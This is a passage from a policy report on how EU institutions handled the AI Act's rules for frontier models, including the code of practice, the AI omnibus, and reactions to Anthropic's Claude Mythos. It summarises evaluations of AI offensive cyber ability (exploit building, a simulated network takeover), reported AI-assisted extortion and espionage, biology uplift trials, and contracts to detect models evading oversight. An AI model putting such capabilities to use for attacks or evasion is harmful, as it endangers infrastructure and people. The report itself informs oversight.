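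The company must also protect the model from theft by insiders and by criminal groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, but the company has to plan for one only if it includes such services among the attackers it expects. That choice would concern a defence ministry. The duty to protect the model lapses if the model is weaker than one that anyone can already download.

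#### Outside testing and the report to the AI Office

Qualified outsiders with no financial or managerial ties to the company must normally test the model as well. The company can skip this step only if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early for suitable testers and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model.

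The company sends the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. It must also contain all relevant test results, including at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so officials can check whether the company's summary is fair. The company generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

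Two provisions limit what officials know on the day a model is released. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The company may also redact passages where national security law requires it. An American company could therefore have to withhold from the AI Office the details of a cyber capability that the US government had classified.

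After release, a signatory has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the signatory learns of its model's involvement. A power company might know within minutes that it is under attack, but only the signatory may be able to discover that the attacker used its model.

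#### How much this adds

Several leading companies already had voluntary safety policies. The AI Futures blog, whose writers want companies to prepare for AGI, argued in 2025 that the code went further because no existing policy covered all four risks and none of the companies was known to have done formal risk modelling for each risk. The requirement to match the state of the art could also raise standards over time, since an improvement at one company becomes a benchmark for the others. CSET cited research that found fewer than half of the firms reviewed did substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

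A company can still complete the paperwork without reducing the risk much. METR (2025), a Californian non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published a template framework based mainly on the code but said it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge a company's work. CSET pointed out that signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

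The AI Futures blog also expected the EU's leverage to shrink, because companies might come to gain more from using their best models for their own research than from selling them in Europe. A fine or a sales ban would then worry them less.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. It is notable that Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed, because the French and German governments had tried in 2023 to keep binding rules for models out of the AI Act, partly with these two firms in mind.

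Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". No Chinese company signed. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, criticised the code for "overreach". Its choice suggests that some companies objected less to testing for dangerous capabilities than to the rules on copyright and transparency. This helps the security argument a little, because ministers who defend the systemic-risk rules can point out that even a critic of the code accepted the safety and security chapter.

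The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the code covers. An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories, and a later one has 21. The list lost eight names and gained one, but none of the eight was a leading model developer. The experts who led the drafting said in a statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about five to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. Most signatories build smaller models, so the security chapter has no practical effect on them.

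The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that signatories can leave the code at any time, though they would still be bound by the AI Act, as Meta is. The Chinese companies are a harder problem for the AI Office because they publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

### Staff and outside evaluators

A model report is useful only if the AI Office can judge whether its conclusions are sound. In 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including just over 40 in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that, according to Virkkunen, most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

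In a statement on the day of publication, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the security chapter called for a much larger safety unit of 100 people, and for 200 people to implement the AI Act as a whole. They also criticised the Commission's hiring. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, had recruited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government salaries and deciding quickly. The experts thought the AI Office would lose such people to London unless it did the same.

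The Commission bought some of the missing expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for six technical assistance contracts worth €9.08 million in total. Five cover the four risks in the code and "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth pays for software to test models that act as agents. The average contract is worth about €1.5 million, which is small compared with the budgets of the companies the AI Office supervises.

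Under the European Union's tender notice, contractors on each of the five risks help the AI Office model how harm could occur and set thresholds. They also build tests that only the Commission can see, which keeps providers from training their models to pass them. The AI Office can order more demanding work, including uplift studies.

| Contract | Organisations known to be involved |
|---|---|
| CBRN | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
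| Loss of control | METR and Epoch AI |
| Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for adversarial testing |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with collaborators |

The CBRN contract runs for three years, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The group will develop risk scenarios and thresholds, test models and regularly brief the Commission on new developments. SecureBio (2026), which specialises in biological threats, said it had already won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. American and European officials may therefore find it easier to compare results, but a mistake in one group's methods could mislead both. Technopolis Group had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code.

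METR's role shows how few organisations can do this work. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reported that the Commission had hired METR to help its regulators spot signs that models might evade human oversight. METR describes the contract as a small part of its income. It accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. The AI Office's adviser therefore depends on the goodwill of companies that the AI Office may have to fine, although this does not make METR's findings unreliable.

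METR and several of the other contractors are also American, so a security ministry that wants independent European knowledge of frontier models would regard these contracts as a stopgap. But the contracts did give the AI Office specialist help before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. In July 2026 the Commission set out plans for an EU evaluation capacity.

#### The signatory taskforce

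Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that aims to make them apply the code consistently. In March 2026 the taskforce worked on how companies should forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier. Companies can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities if they explain their assumptions. Without a common approach, officials could not tell whether two companies that gave different dates disagreed about the technology or had defined their tiers differently.

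These forecasts could be the most valuable information in the system for a security ministry. If three companies expected to pass a dangerous cyber tier within six months, a government could use that time to repair hospital networks. But the code sends the forecasts to the AI Office under confidentiality rules and does not require anyone to pass them to interior ministries or national cyber agencies.

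At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how information about how models are used in practice could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This information matters for misuse because attackers may combine a model with tools that its testers never considered.

### Evidence that models help novices in biology

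The CBRN argument depends heavily on how much uplift people without specialist training get from models. Several studies published by early 2026 found large effects when participants worked on paper or at a computer and much weaker ones when they worked in a laboratory.

In April 2025 Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists, who answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet, got 22% right on average. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The result shows that a model can hold knowledge that is rare even among specialists, but the test does not measure whether a beginner could use it.

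Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, addressed that question more directly. Small groups of participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The groups were too small for a precise estimate, and someone with a good written plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon. But Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training, so it released the model with stricter protections.

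A larger study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), compared novices who had access to AI models with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with a model were about four times as accurate (uncertainty range 2.6 to 6.9). They also did better than experts who used only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert results.

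The strongest evidence on practical work, however, shows no clear benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without AI models for eight weeks. Their tasks were harmless substitutes for the steps of producing a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within the range of chance.

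That trial is reassuring but leaves considerable doubt. Only about nine people across both groups completed the sequence, so the researchers could not have detected a moderate effect. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from modestly less likely to more than twice as likely. Participants also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

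These conflicting results matter for the code because each provider chooses how to measure its CBRN tiers. A company that defined a dangerous tier by performance on written questions might have concluded in 2025 that its model had reached it. If the company had instead based the tier on novices' success in a laboratory, it could have concluded that the same model had not. It would have to justify its choice to the AI Office, which is one reason the thresholds that FAR.AI's group develops could matter more than any single test result.

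### Biosecurity measures outside the AI Act

While the AI Office prepared to supervise models, other parts of the Commission worked on biological threats by more traditional means. On 9 July 2025, a day before the code came out, the Commission adopted a medical countermeasures strategy, with CBRN threats among its priorities, to speed up the development and supply of vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment. Countermeasures also help against natural outbreaks, so health ministers can support them without taking a position on AI.

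The Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would intervene earlier, when an attacker tries to buy materials. The proposal mostly aims to help European biotechnology companies grow, but its biosecurity rules would require sellers of synthetic DNA and related products of concern to check what customers order and whether they have a legitimate need for it. An attacker with an excellent AI model might still need to buy these products, and a seller who refuses a suspicious order stops that attacker whichever model gave the advice.

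This partly weakens the argument that governments have few alternatives to model oversight for dealing with biological threats. Checks on DNA orders work even against people using Chinese or downloaded models, which the AI Office has little control over. But the checks can't fully replace model oversight, because they depend on sellers recognising dangerous orders, and an attacker could use a supplier in a country without such rules. The people who design these checks could also use tests of frontier models to learn which kinds of help attackers are likely to receive.

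In ProtectEU, the Commission had promised a CBRN action plan for 2026, and this plan gave interior ministries a chance to connect these efforts. If they asked for the plan to draw on the AI Office's CBRN findings, they would have a practical reason to want good information from model providers.

### Why cyber was the easier argument to make

By the end of 2025 advocates could describe actual cases of cyber misuse. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and extort them. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and that the AI had carried out most of the campaign. Both accounts came from Anthropic itself, which has commercial reasons to present its models as powerful but little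 to gain from admitting that its safeguards failed.

There was no comparable public case of a biological attack, so advocates had to rely on trials with conflicting results and on the scale of the possible harm. They also could not safely publish the most persuasive evidence, whereas a cyber agency can publish a flaw found by a model after the vendor has fixed it.

| | Cyber offence | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
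| Public cases by the end of 2025 | Extortion and espionage | No comparable attack |
| EU bodies | ENISA, a dedicated cybersecurity agency | Several bodies for disease control, health emergencies and policing |
| National bodies | Cyber agencies and incident response teams | Health, interior, defence and civil protection services |
| Main measures other than model oversight | Patching and network defence | Countermeasures, disease surveillance and checks on DNA orders |

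The institutions for cyber and biological threats also differed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and supports governments and EU bodies but does not supervise AI models. Virkkunen told Parliament that it was already helping the Commission department that contains the AI Office. National cyber agencies had staff who could understand a test result and act on it the same day. For biological threats, the EU has a disease control centre and a department for health emergencies, while Europol helps national police investigate terrorism. A warning about a model's biological capabilities could concern all of these bodies, but none would clearly be responsible for it.

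The same division existed inside the AI Office. Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity as a particular strength of the safety unit, while the Commission used outside contractors for much of its CBRN testing. Officials could therefore talk to cyber agencies as fellow specialists, but with health and civil protection services they had to rely more on what FAR.AI's group could explain. That group began its three-year contract only in early 2026.

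## Digital ministries and the simplification of the AI Act, November 2025 to June 2026

In November 2025 the Commission reopened the AI Act to simplify it, which gave governments a chance to weaken, delay or strengthen the systemic-risk rules. The resulting law, known as the AI omnibus, postponed many of the Act's other rules but left the systemic-risk rules unchanged. But governments argued mostly about other parts of the Act, so this outcome is weak evidence of their views on security.

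### What the Commission proposed

Several governments already hoped to postpone at least part of the Act, according to *AI Regulation*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. In September 2025 Denmark, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, asked the other governments whether delays in writing technical standards justified a "pause". Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* describes the governments as split.

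The European Commission argued for simplification on competitiveness grounds. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 19 November 2025, it promised to lighten burdens on businesses and administrations and estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It did not assess alternatives because it considered the changes technical.

The main change concerned the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software and AI in medical devices. These rules cover particular uses of AI, not the models themselves. They were due to apply from August 2026 for some types of system and August 2027 for others. The Commission wanted to delay them until standards or other guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second.

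That reason for delay did not hold for the rules on general-purpose models, which already applied and had the code of practice to support them. The Commission did propose two changes that would affect frontier models indirectly. It would give up its power to make the code generally valid across the EU through a legal act, and the AI Office would supervise many more of the AI systems that companies build on general-purpose models.

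The Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could redeploy. That is more people than the Office's safety unit had in 2026, but they would supervise AI systems and run a test environment for companies, not evaluate frontier models for cyber or CBRN risks.

### What governments asked for before Claude Mythos

Governments negotiated the omnibus in a group of diplomats responsible for simplification laws. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion note for the AGS on 15 December* (2025) set out Denmark's agenda for the group's first discussion. Denmark asked four questions, all about the timetable for high-risk systems. Bulgaria replied, in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025), that longer deadlines were necessary.

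By February 2026 the governments' comments and amendments filled 226 pages. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that Greece suggested December 2027 as the date for all high-risk rules, while the Czech Republic suggested August 2028. Austria wanted fixed dates but was open to postponing fines. Bulgaria, Germany, Denmark and Finland reportedly favoured "the original timetable". That phrase probably referred to the dates in the Commission's proposal, since Bulgaria had already asked for longer deadlines and Denmark wrote later that month that an extension should remain the main aim.

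Governments said more about the AI Office in a second round of comments that month. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains replies from 21 of them. Although Germany had opposed binding model rules in 2023, it thought it important for the Office to oversee AI systems made by providers of models with systemic risk, except systems covered by product safety laws. But Germany did not cite security as a reason, and it remained sceptical of moving more supervision to Brussels, especially from financial regulators.

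Poland came closest to making a security argument. It wanted the AI Office to coordinate with EU and national cybersecurity authorities when supervising general-purpose models and related systems, and to have enough staff and equipment to handle incidents as effectively as specialised agencies. It added that cyber defences should be ready for attackers who use AI. Poland did not propose stricter duties for model providers, and in the same comments it worried that the Commission would gain too much power over national supervisors and too much access to public bodies' data.

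Other governments were mainly concerned about national powers:

- Estonia questioned why national authorities would be insufficient, and wanted to limit the Office's role to cross-border cases.
- Ireland urged caution until governments could judge whether a similar division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked.
- Austria insisted that supervision of AI in policing, border control and the courts stay with independent national authorities.
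- Sweden objected that the Office might demand work that national authorities lacked the powers or resources to do.

CBRN weapons do not appear in the Commission's reasons for the proposal, in Denmark's questions or in the recitals of the final law. A government may have raised them in private or elsewhere in its comments, but they did not shape the main negotiation.

### How the Council and Parliament reached a deal

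The Council and Parliament settled most of their positions before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April. Ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 13 March, and Parliament's two lead committees adopted theirs on 18 March. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* that both institutions wanted fixed dates for the delayed high-risk rules. Both also wanted to keep a simplified registration duty that the Commission had proposed to scrap.

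Governments were also willing to use the simplification law to add a safeguard when enough of them wanted one. France and Spain had asked for a ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent. Stieffatre reported in *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* that the ban was missing from the Council's draft of 5 March. Eight days later, ambassadors included it in their position.

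Neither the Parliament nor the Council fully accepted the Commission's plan for the AI Office. *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article on the legal blog Inside Privacy, notes that both drafts added cases in which national authorities would stay in charge. In the Council's March draft, these cases included systems provided by police forces, border authorities, courts and financial institutions.

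EU negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws. Parliament wanted lighter rules for AI in products that those laws already cover. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the Council had to show it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. DigitalEurope, an industry association, praised Parliament and Germany for pushing simplification and warned of up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs. That is more than 70 times the Commission's highest estimate of its proposal's savings, though the two figures measure different things.

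The negotiators reached agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) cites critics who saw Europe giving in to large technology companies. The European Commission welcomed "simpler, innovation-friendly rules" in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The most visible concession, to machinery makers, moved AI in machines out of the Act's direct requirements and into machinery law, where the Commission must write comparable safety requirements.

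### What happened to the systemic-risk rules

The Council approved the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), on 29 June. The regulation did not change the duties on providers of frontier models or the Commission's powers to enforce them.

| Part of the AI Act | Change in the omnibus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of models with systemic risk, including the compute threshold | None | Kept |
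| Duties to test models, reduce risks, report incidents and secure models | None | Kept |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine model providers from 2 August 2026 | None | Kept, with no delay |
| Code of practice | Commission can no longer give it general validity by a legal act | Slightly weakened |
| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Wider powers, with exceptions | Strengthened |
| AI Office's resources | A general duty to provide adequate resources | Depends on the budget |
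| Rules for high-risk AI systems | New dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | Delayed by 16 and 12 months |

The change to the code matters little in practice. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the Commission must publish its assessment.

#### The AI Office's new powers over systems

The larger change is that the AI Office alone now enforces the Act's rules for providers of products built on general-purpose models, such as chatbots, when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the product. The Office also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities generally still supervise a bank that builds a customer service tool on another company's model.

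For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can make a company's promises legally binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a company cooperate or comply.

These inspection powers do not extend to the systemic-risk rules, for which the Commission still relies on requests for information and model evaluations. Separate Commission rules from 2026 set out how it would carry out those evaluations and require it to specify the technical access it needs from a provider. The omnibus may still help indirectly, because officials can use what they find in an inspection for any purpose under the AI Act. Evidence about a chatbot could therefore probably support a case about the model behind it.

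Security bodies gained much less. The European Union left the supervision of AI systems used to run critical infrastructure, such as power and water networks, to national authorities. If a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision causes a serious incident, the Office must pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider is based, but it need not inform a cybersecurity agency. The Office also cannot use information from its inspections for purposes outside the AI Act. Poland asked for coordination with cybersecurity authorities, but the final law did not include it.

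The law also does not specify how many people the AI Office should employ. It calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise but leaves the amount of funding to the EU's budget negotiations. The Office could end up with more companies to supervise but little extra capacity to test frontier models.

### What digital ministers discussed after Claude Mythos

Digital ministers held an informal meeting in Nicosia on 29 and 30 April, three weeks after the Mythos announcement. By then, finance ministries and cyber agencies were responding to the model. According to Politis' *EU Ministers Push Faster Action on AI, Child Safety, Infrastructure*, the digital ministers focused on faster AI adoption, child safety online and the resilience of critical infrastructure.

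The infrastructure discussion could have extended to frontier models. Nicodemos Damianou, the Cypriot minister who hosted the meeting, called for stronger collective resilience against evolving cyber threats. Virkkunen warned of hybrid threats and mentioned cable security and drone detection. In the remarks that Politis reported, neither connected these threats to duties on AI providers. Politis covered the press conference, so ministers may have discussed Mythos in private. But the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) show that when Cyprus reported back to the June Council, it listed the meeting's results under the protection of minors.

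On 8 June ministers from the D9+, an informal group of 13 digitally advanced member states, met in Luxembourg with Cyprus. Their stated themes were competitiveness and protecting minors online. Luxembourg had described these themes as the meeting's outcomes four days beforehand, in the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the D9+ Ministerial meeting* (2026).

In D9+'s *Luxembourg Declaration* (2026), 14 ministers called for fewer critical dependencies, more European digital capacity and continued simplification. They also wanted to examine whether EU digital law needed a "more substantial revision", starting with how authorities share responsibility for enforcing it. Such a review could reopen the question of the AI Office's role. The declaration did not mention frontier models, cyberattacks or CBRN weapons. Slovenia's interior minister, who was also responsible for public administration,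 signed it, which shows that a minister with a security portfolio can take part in digital policy without making a security argument.

Neither France nor Germany belongs to the D9+, but both spoke at the Telecommunications Council the next day. Its agenda covered digital wallets for businesses, telecoms networks, cybersecurity law, cooperation with the UN's telecommunications agency and technological sovereignty. According to the Council of the European Union's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026), ministers broadly supported a stronger ENISA. They raised the risks of AI in the discussion on UN cooperation, mainly as a reason for international standards and a human-centred approach. The omnibus was on the agenda only as an information item.

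Most ministers' public remarks that day were about European suppliers and control over data, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States say Tech Sovereignty Package is "moving in the right direction"* reports. The omnibus talks had dealt with different questions, so these remarks are hard to compare with the positions governments took there. Still, no known statement after 7 April shows a government citing Mythos to defend the model rules.

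| Government | Omnibus comments, February to March | Known positions after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | AI Office should oversee systems from providers of systemic-risk models | More simplification in the omnibus, and no extra bureaucracy in a new cloud and AI law |
| Poland | AI Office should coordinate with cybersecurity authorities | The same sovereignty standards in every country |
| France | Ban sexual deepfakes, drop the registration duty | European preference in public procurement and a common fund for large European firms |
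| Sweden | Limit the demands the AI Office can make of national authorities | Make data easier to move in case a foreign government cuts off a cloud service |
| Spain | Ban sexual deepfakes | Balance open markets with European autonomy |

Sweden's concern about a foreign "kill switch" was a security argument about access to services. The support for ENISA concerned cyber defence, and the French proposals were meant to build up European companies.

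### What the survival of the model rules can prove

The Commission left the systemic-risk duties out of its proposal almost five months before Claude Mythos was announced, and ambassadors agreed on the Council's position in March, also before the announcement. Mythos therefore could not have influenced either decision. It could have influenced only the final talks, and the public dispute at that stage was about product safety laws.

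A digital minister with no interest in cyber or CBRN risks could have agreed to leave the model rules alone for simpler reasons. The rules were already in force, and they were not held up by the late standards that justified postponing the high-risk rules. They also applied to a small number of companies, most of them foreign, so changing them would have saved typical European businesses little.

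The survival of the rules on AI models still suggests that most digital ministries had come to accept them, or at least thought them not worth opposing. Governments that wanted to weaken the rules had months to propose amendments to a law that was already open for revision, and the political mood was sympathetic to them. If hostility to the rules had been as strong as in 2023, some governments would probably have tried to postpone enforcement beyond August 2026.

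Similarly, the lack of stronger rules is only weak evidence that governments were unconcerned about security. The ban on sexual deepfakes shows that governments could add safeguards, but it entered the Council's position before the talks with Parliament began. A government that wanted stricter model rules after Mythos would have had to raise a new subject during those talks, with the August deadline approaching. Finland had already warned in February that new prohibitions could delay the law.

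The public positions show only that digital ministries left the systemic-risk rules in place while they worked on other priorities. The instructions that governments sent their negotiators in April and May would be better evidence, because they might record any request from an interior ministry or cyber agency for digital ministries to protect those rules.

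## Finance ministries, cyber agencies and Parliament after Claude Mythos, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. Most of the cyber agencies, central banks, finance ministers and members of the European Parliament who reacted over the next six weeks wanted access to the model, better defences or a European equivalent. Few asked for tighter oversight of Anthropic, partly because their main complaint was that it had shared the model with too few organisations.

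### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start.

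Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The company hoped to offer equally capable models widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

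This was structured access, and Anthropic chose the recipients. None of the eleven partners was headquartered in Europe. Anthropic had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

### How strong the evidence was

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), compares the new model with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best. In one test, the models had to build working attacks from flaws that Opus had found in the Firefox browser and Mozilla had since repaired. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more.

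Another test covered about 1,000 open-source projects. Each model had one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused on a scale from one to five. Opus reached level three once and no higher. Mythos reached level five, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

A thousand runs of Claude Mythos against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. A criminal gang with access to a similar model could afford that.

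Outsiders could check only a small part of the flaws Claude Mythos reported, because software makers had not yet patched more than 99% of them and Anthropic kept the details secret. Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

Two findings by Carlini and colleagues bear directly on the case for oversight. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack the next morning. The model thus helped security novices build an attack, although they were already software engineers. The researchers also said they had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, any company that improves its general-purpose model may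 end up with a dangerous one, which is a reason to regulate such models as a class.

Britain's AI Security Institute provided independent evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute first used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

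The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the takeover.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say how it would perform against good defences.

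Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* later compared results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a major advance in turning known flaws into attacks. By then it was hard to deny that frontier models make attackers more capable. But the institute advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep good logs, which supported the case for spending on defences first.

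### Cyber agencies ask what the model can do

The German cyber agency, BSI, was the first in the EU known to have spoken to Anthropic. On 11 April its president, Claudia Plattner, said BSI had talked to the developers but had not been able to test the model. According to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa, Plattner expected upheaval in how organisations deal with software flaws and saw "questions of national and European security and sovereignty".

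Plattner's security statement concerned a specific frontier model and came from a body that reports to an interior ministry. It contained no demand for new duties on Anthropic.

Of the eight European cyber agencies Politico asked, only Germany's BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's article *Anthropic*. Some authorities had received partial information, but only the British institute could use the model. In Schaefer (2026), *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, University of Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggested that this might be because Anthropic wants only the best outside testers. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with an institute with a proven record.

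By late April, some European cybersecurity officials wanted Europe to build its own AI for hacking and defence, according to *Europe urged to build rival AI after Anthropic's Mythos debut* (Gülen, 2026).

Heise online also pointed out that the AI Act covers only models on the EU market, which seemed to leave European authorities without legal recourse. But Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

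Whether the AI Act's systemic-risk rules applied to Mythos depended partly on who was using it. The Act covers any model supplied in the course of business for use in the EU, whether paid or free. If Anthropic had let even one European bank use Mythos, the Commission might have been able to argue that the rules applied. The demand for access could therefore have strengthened oversight, although the officials who made it gave other reasons.

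### Central banks and finance ministers ask for access

Banks had particular reason to worry because they rely on old, closely connected software, and a flaw in one system can affect many others. JPMorganChase was among Anthropic's partners, but no European bank had access. On 29 April Michael Theurer, chief banking supervisor at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, told Reuters that the Commission and European governments should officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", to share the technology. Canepa reports in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* that the banks Theurer had met understood the threat but could not test what the model would find in their systems.

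The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, wanted all relevant institutions to have access to Claude Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*. Access was a popular request partly because it appealed to officials worried about European firms falling behind as well as to those worried about attacks. Oversight did not appeal to both groups, since many governments still saw rules for AI models as a cost to business.

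Theurer was right to look to Washington, because the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. It reportedly feared that the company lacked the computing power to serve them without affecting the government's use. A European regulator could put pressure on Anthropic but had far less influence over the US government.

The Next Web also reported that members of a Discord group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor's systems. The systemic-risk duties include protecting a model from intruders, so anyone defending those duties could have cited the incident. There is no public record of Theurer, Nagel or a finance minister doing so.

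The Eurogroup, an informal body of euro-area finance ministers that does not pass laws, discussed Mythos on 4 May. Before the meeting, Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said Europe had to work out how to defend itself and "ensure our companies have access to these models". He also urged Europe to consider "regulatory and legislative instruments such as the AI Act", according to Bloomberg's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences*. People familiar with the talks said he repeated this position to the other ministers.

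Cuerpo came closer than any other finance minister to linking Mythos with rules for AI models. But it is unclear from his reported remarks whether he wanted stricter duties for Anthropic or a legal means of obtaining access. The Spanish government was taking part in the omnibus negotiations, which ended three days later without changing the systemic-risk rules. No public evidence connects his remarks with Spain's position there.

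His colleagues complained that they were judging the risk from rumours and asked for better information. They could have turned to the AI Office, but it would not have the power to enforce requests for information for another three months. The Eurogroup's president, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, said ministers would have to return to the subject.

The European Central Bank was also concerned with defence. Its vice-president, Luis de Guindos, told members of Parliament that payment systems needed protection before attackers learned of any weaknesses. Its president, Christine Lagarde, described Anthropic as "a responsible company" that had recognised the danger of its model. Central bankers who took that view had little reason to ask for tougher supervision of Anthropic in particular.

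### Parliament questions the Commission

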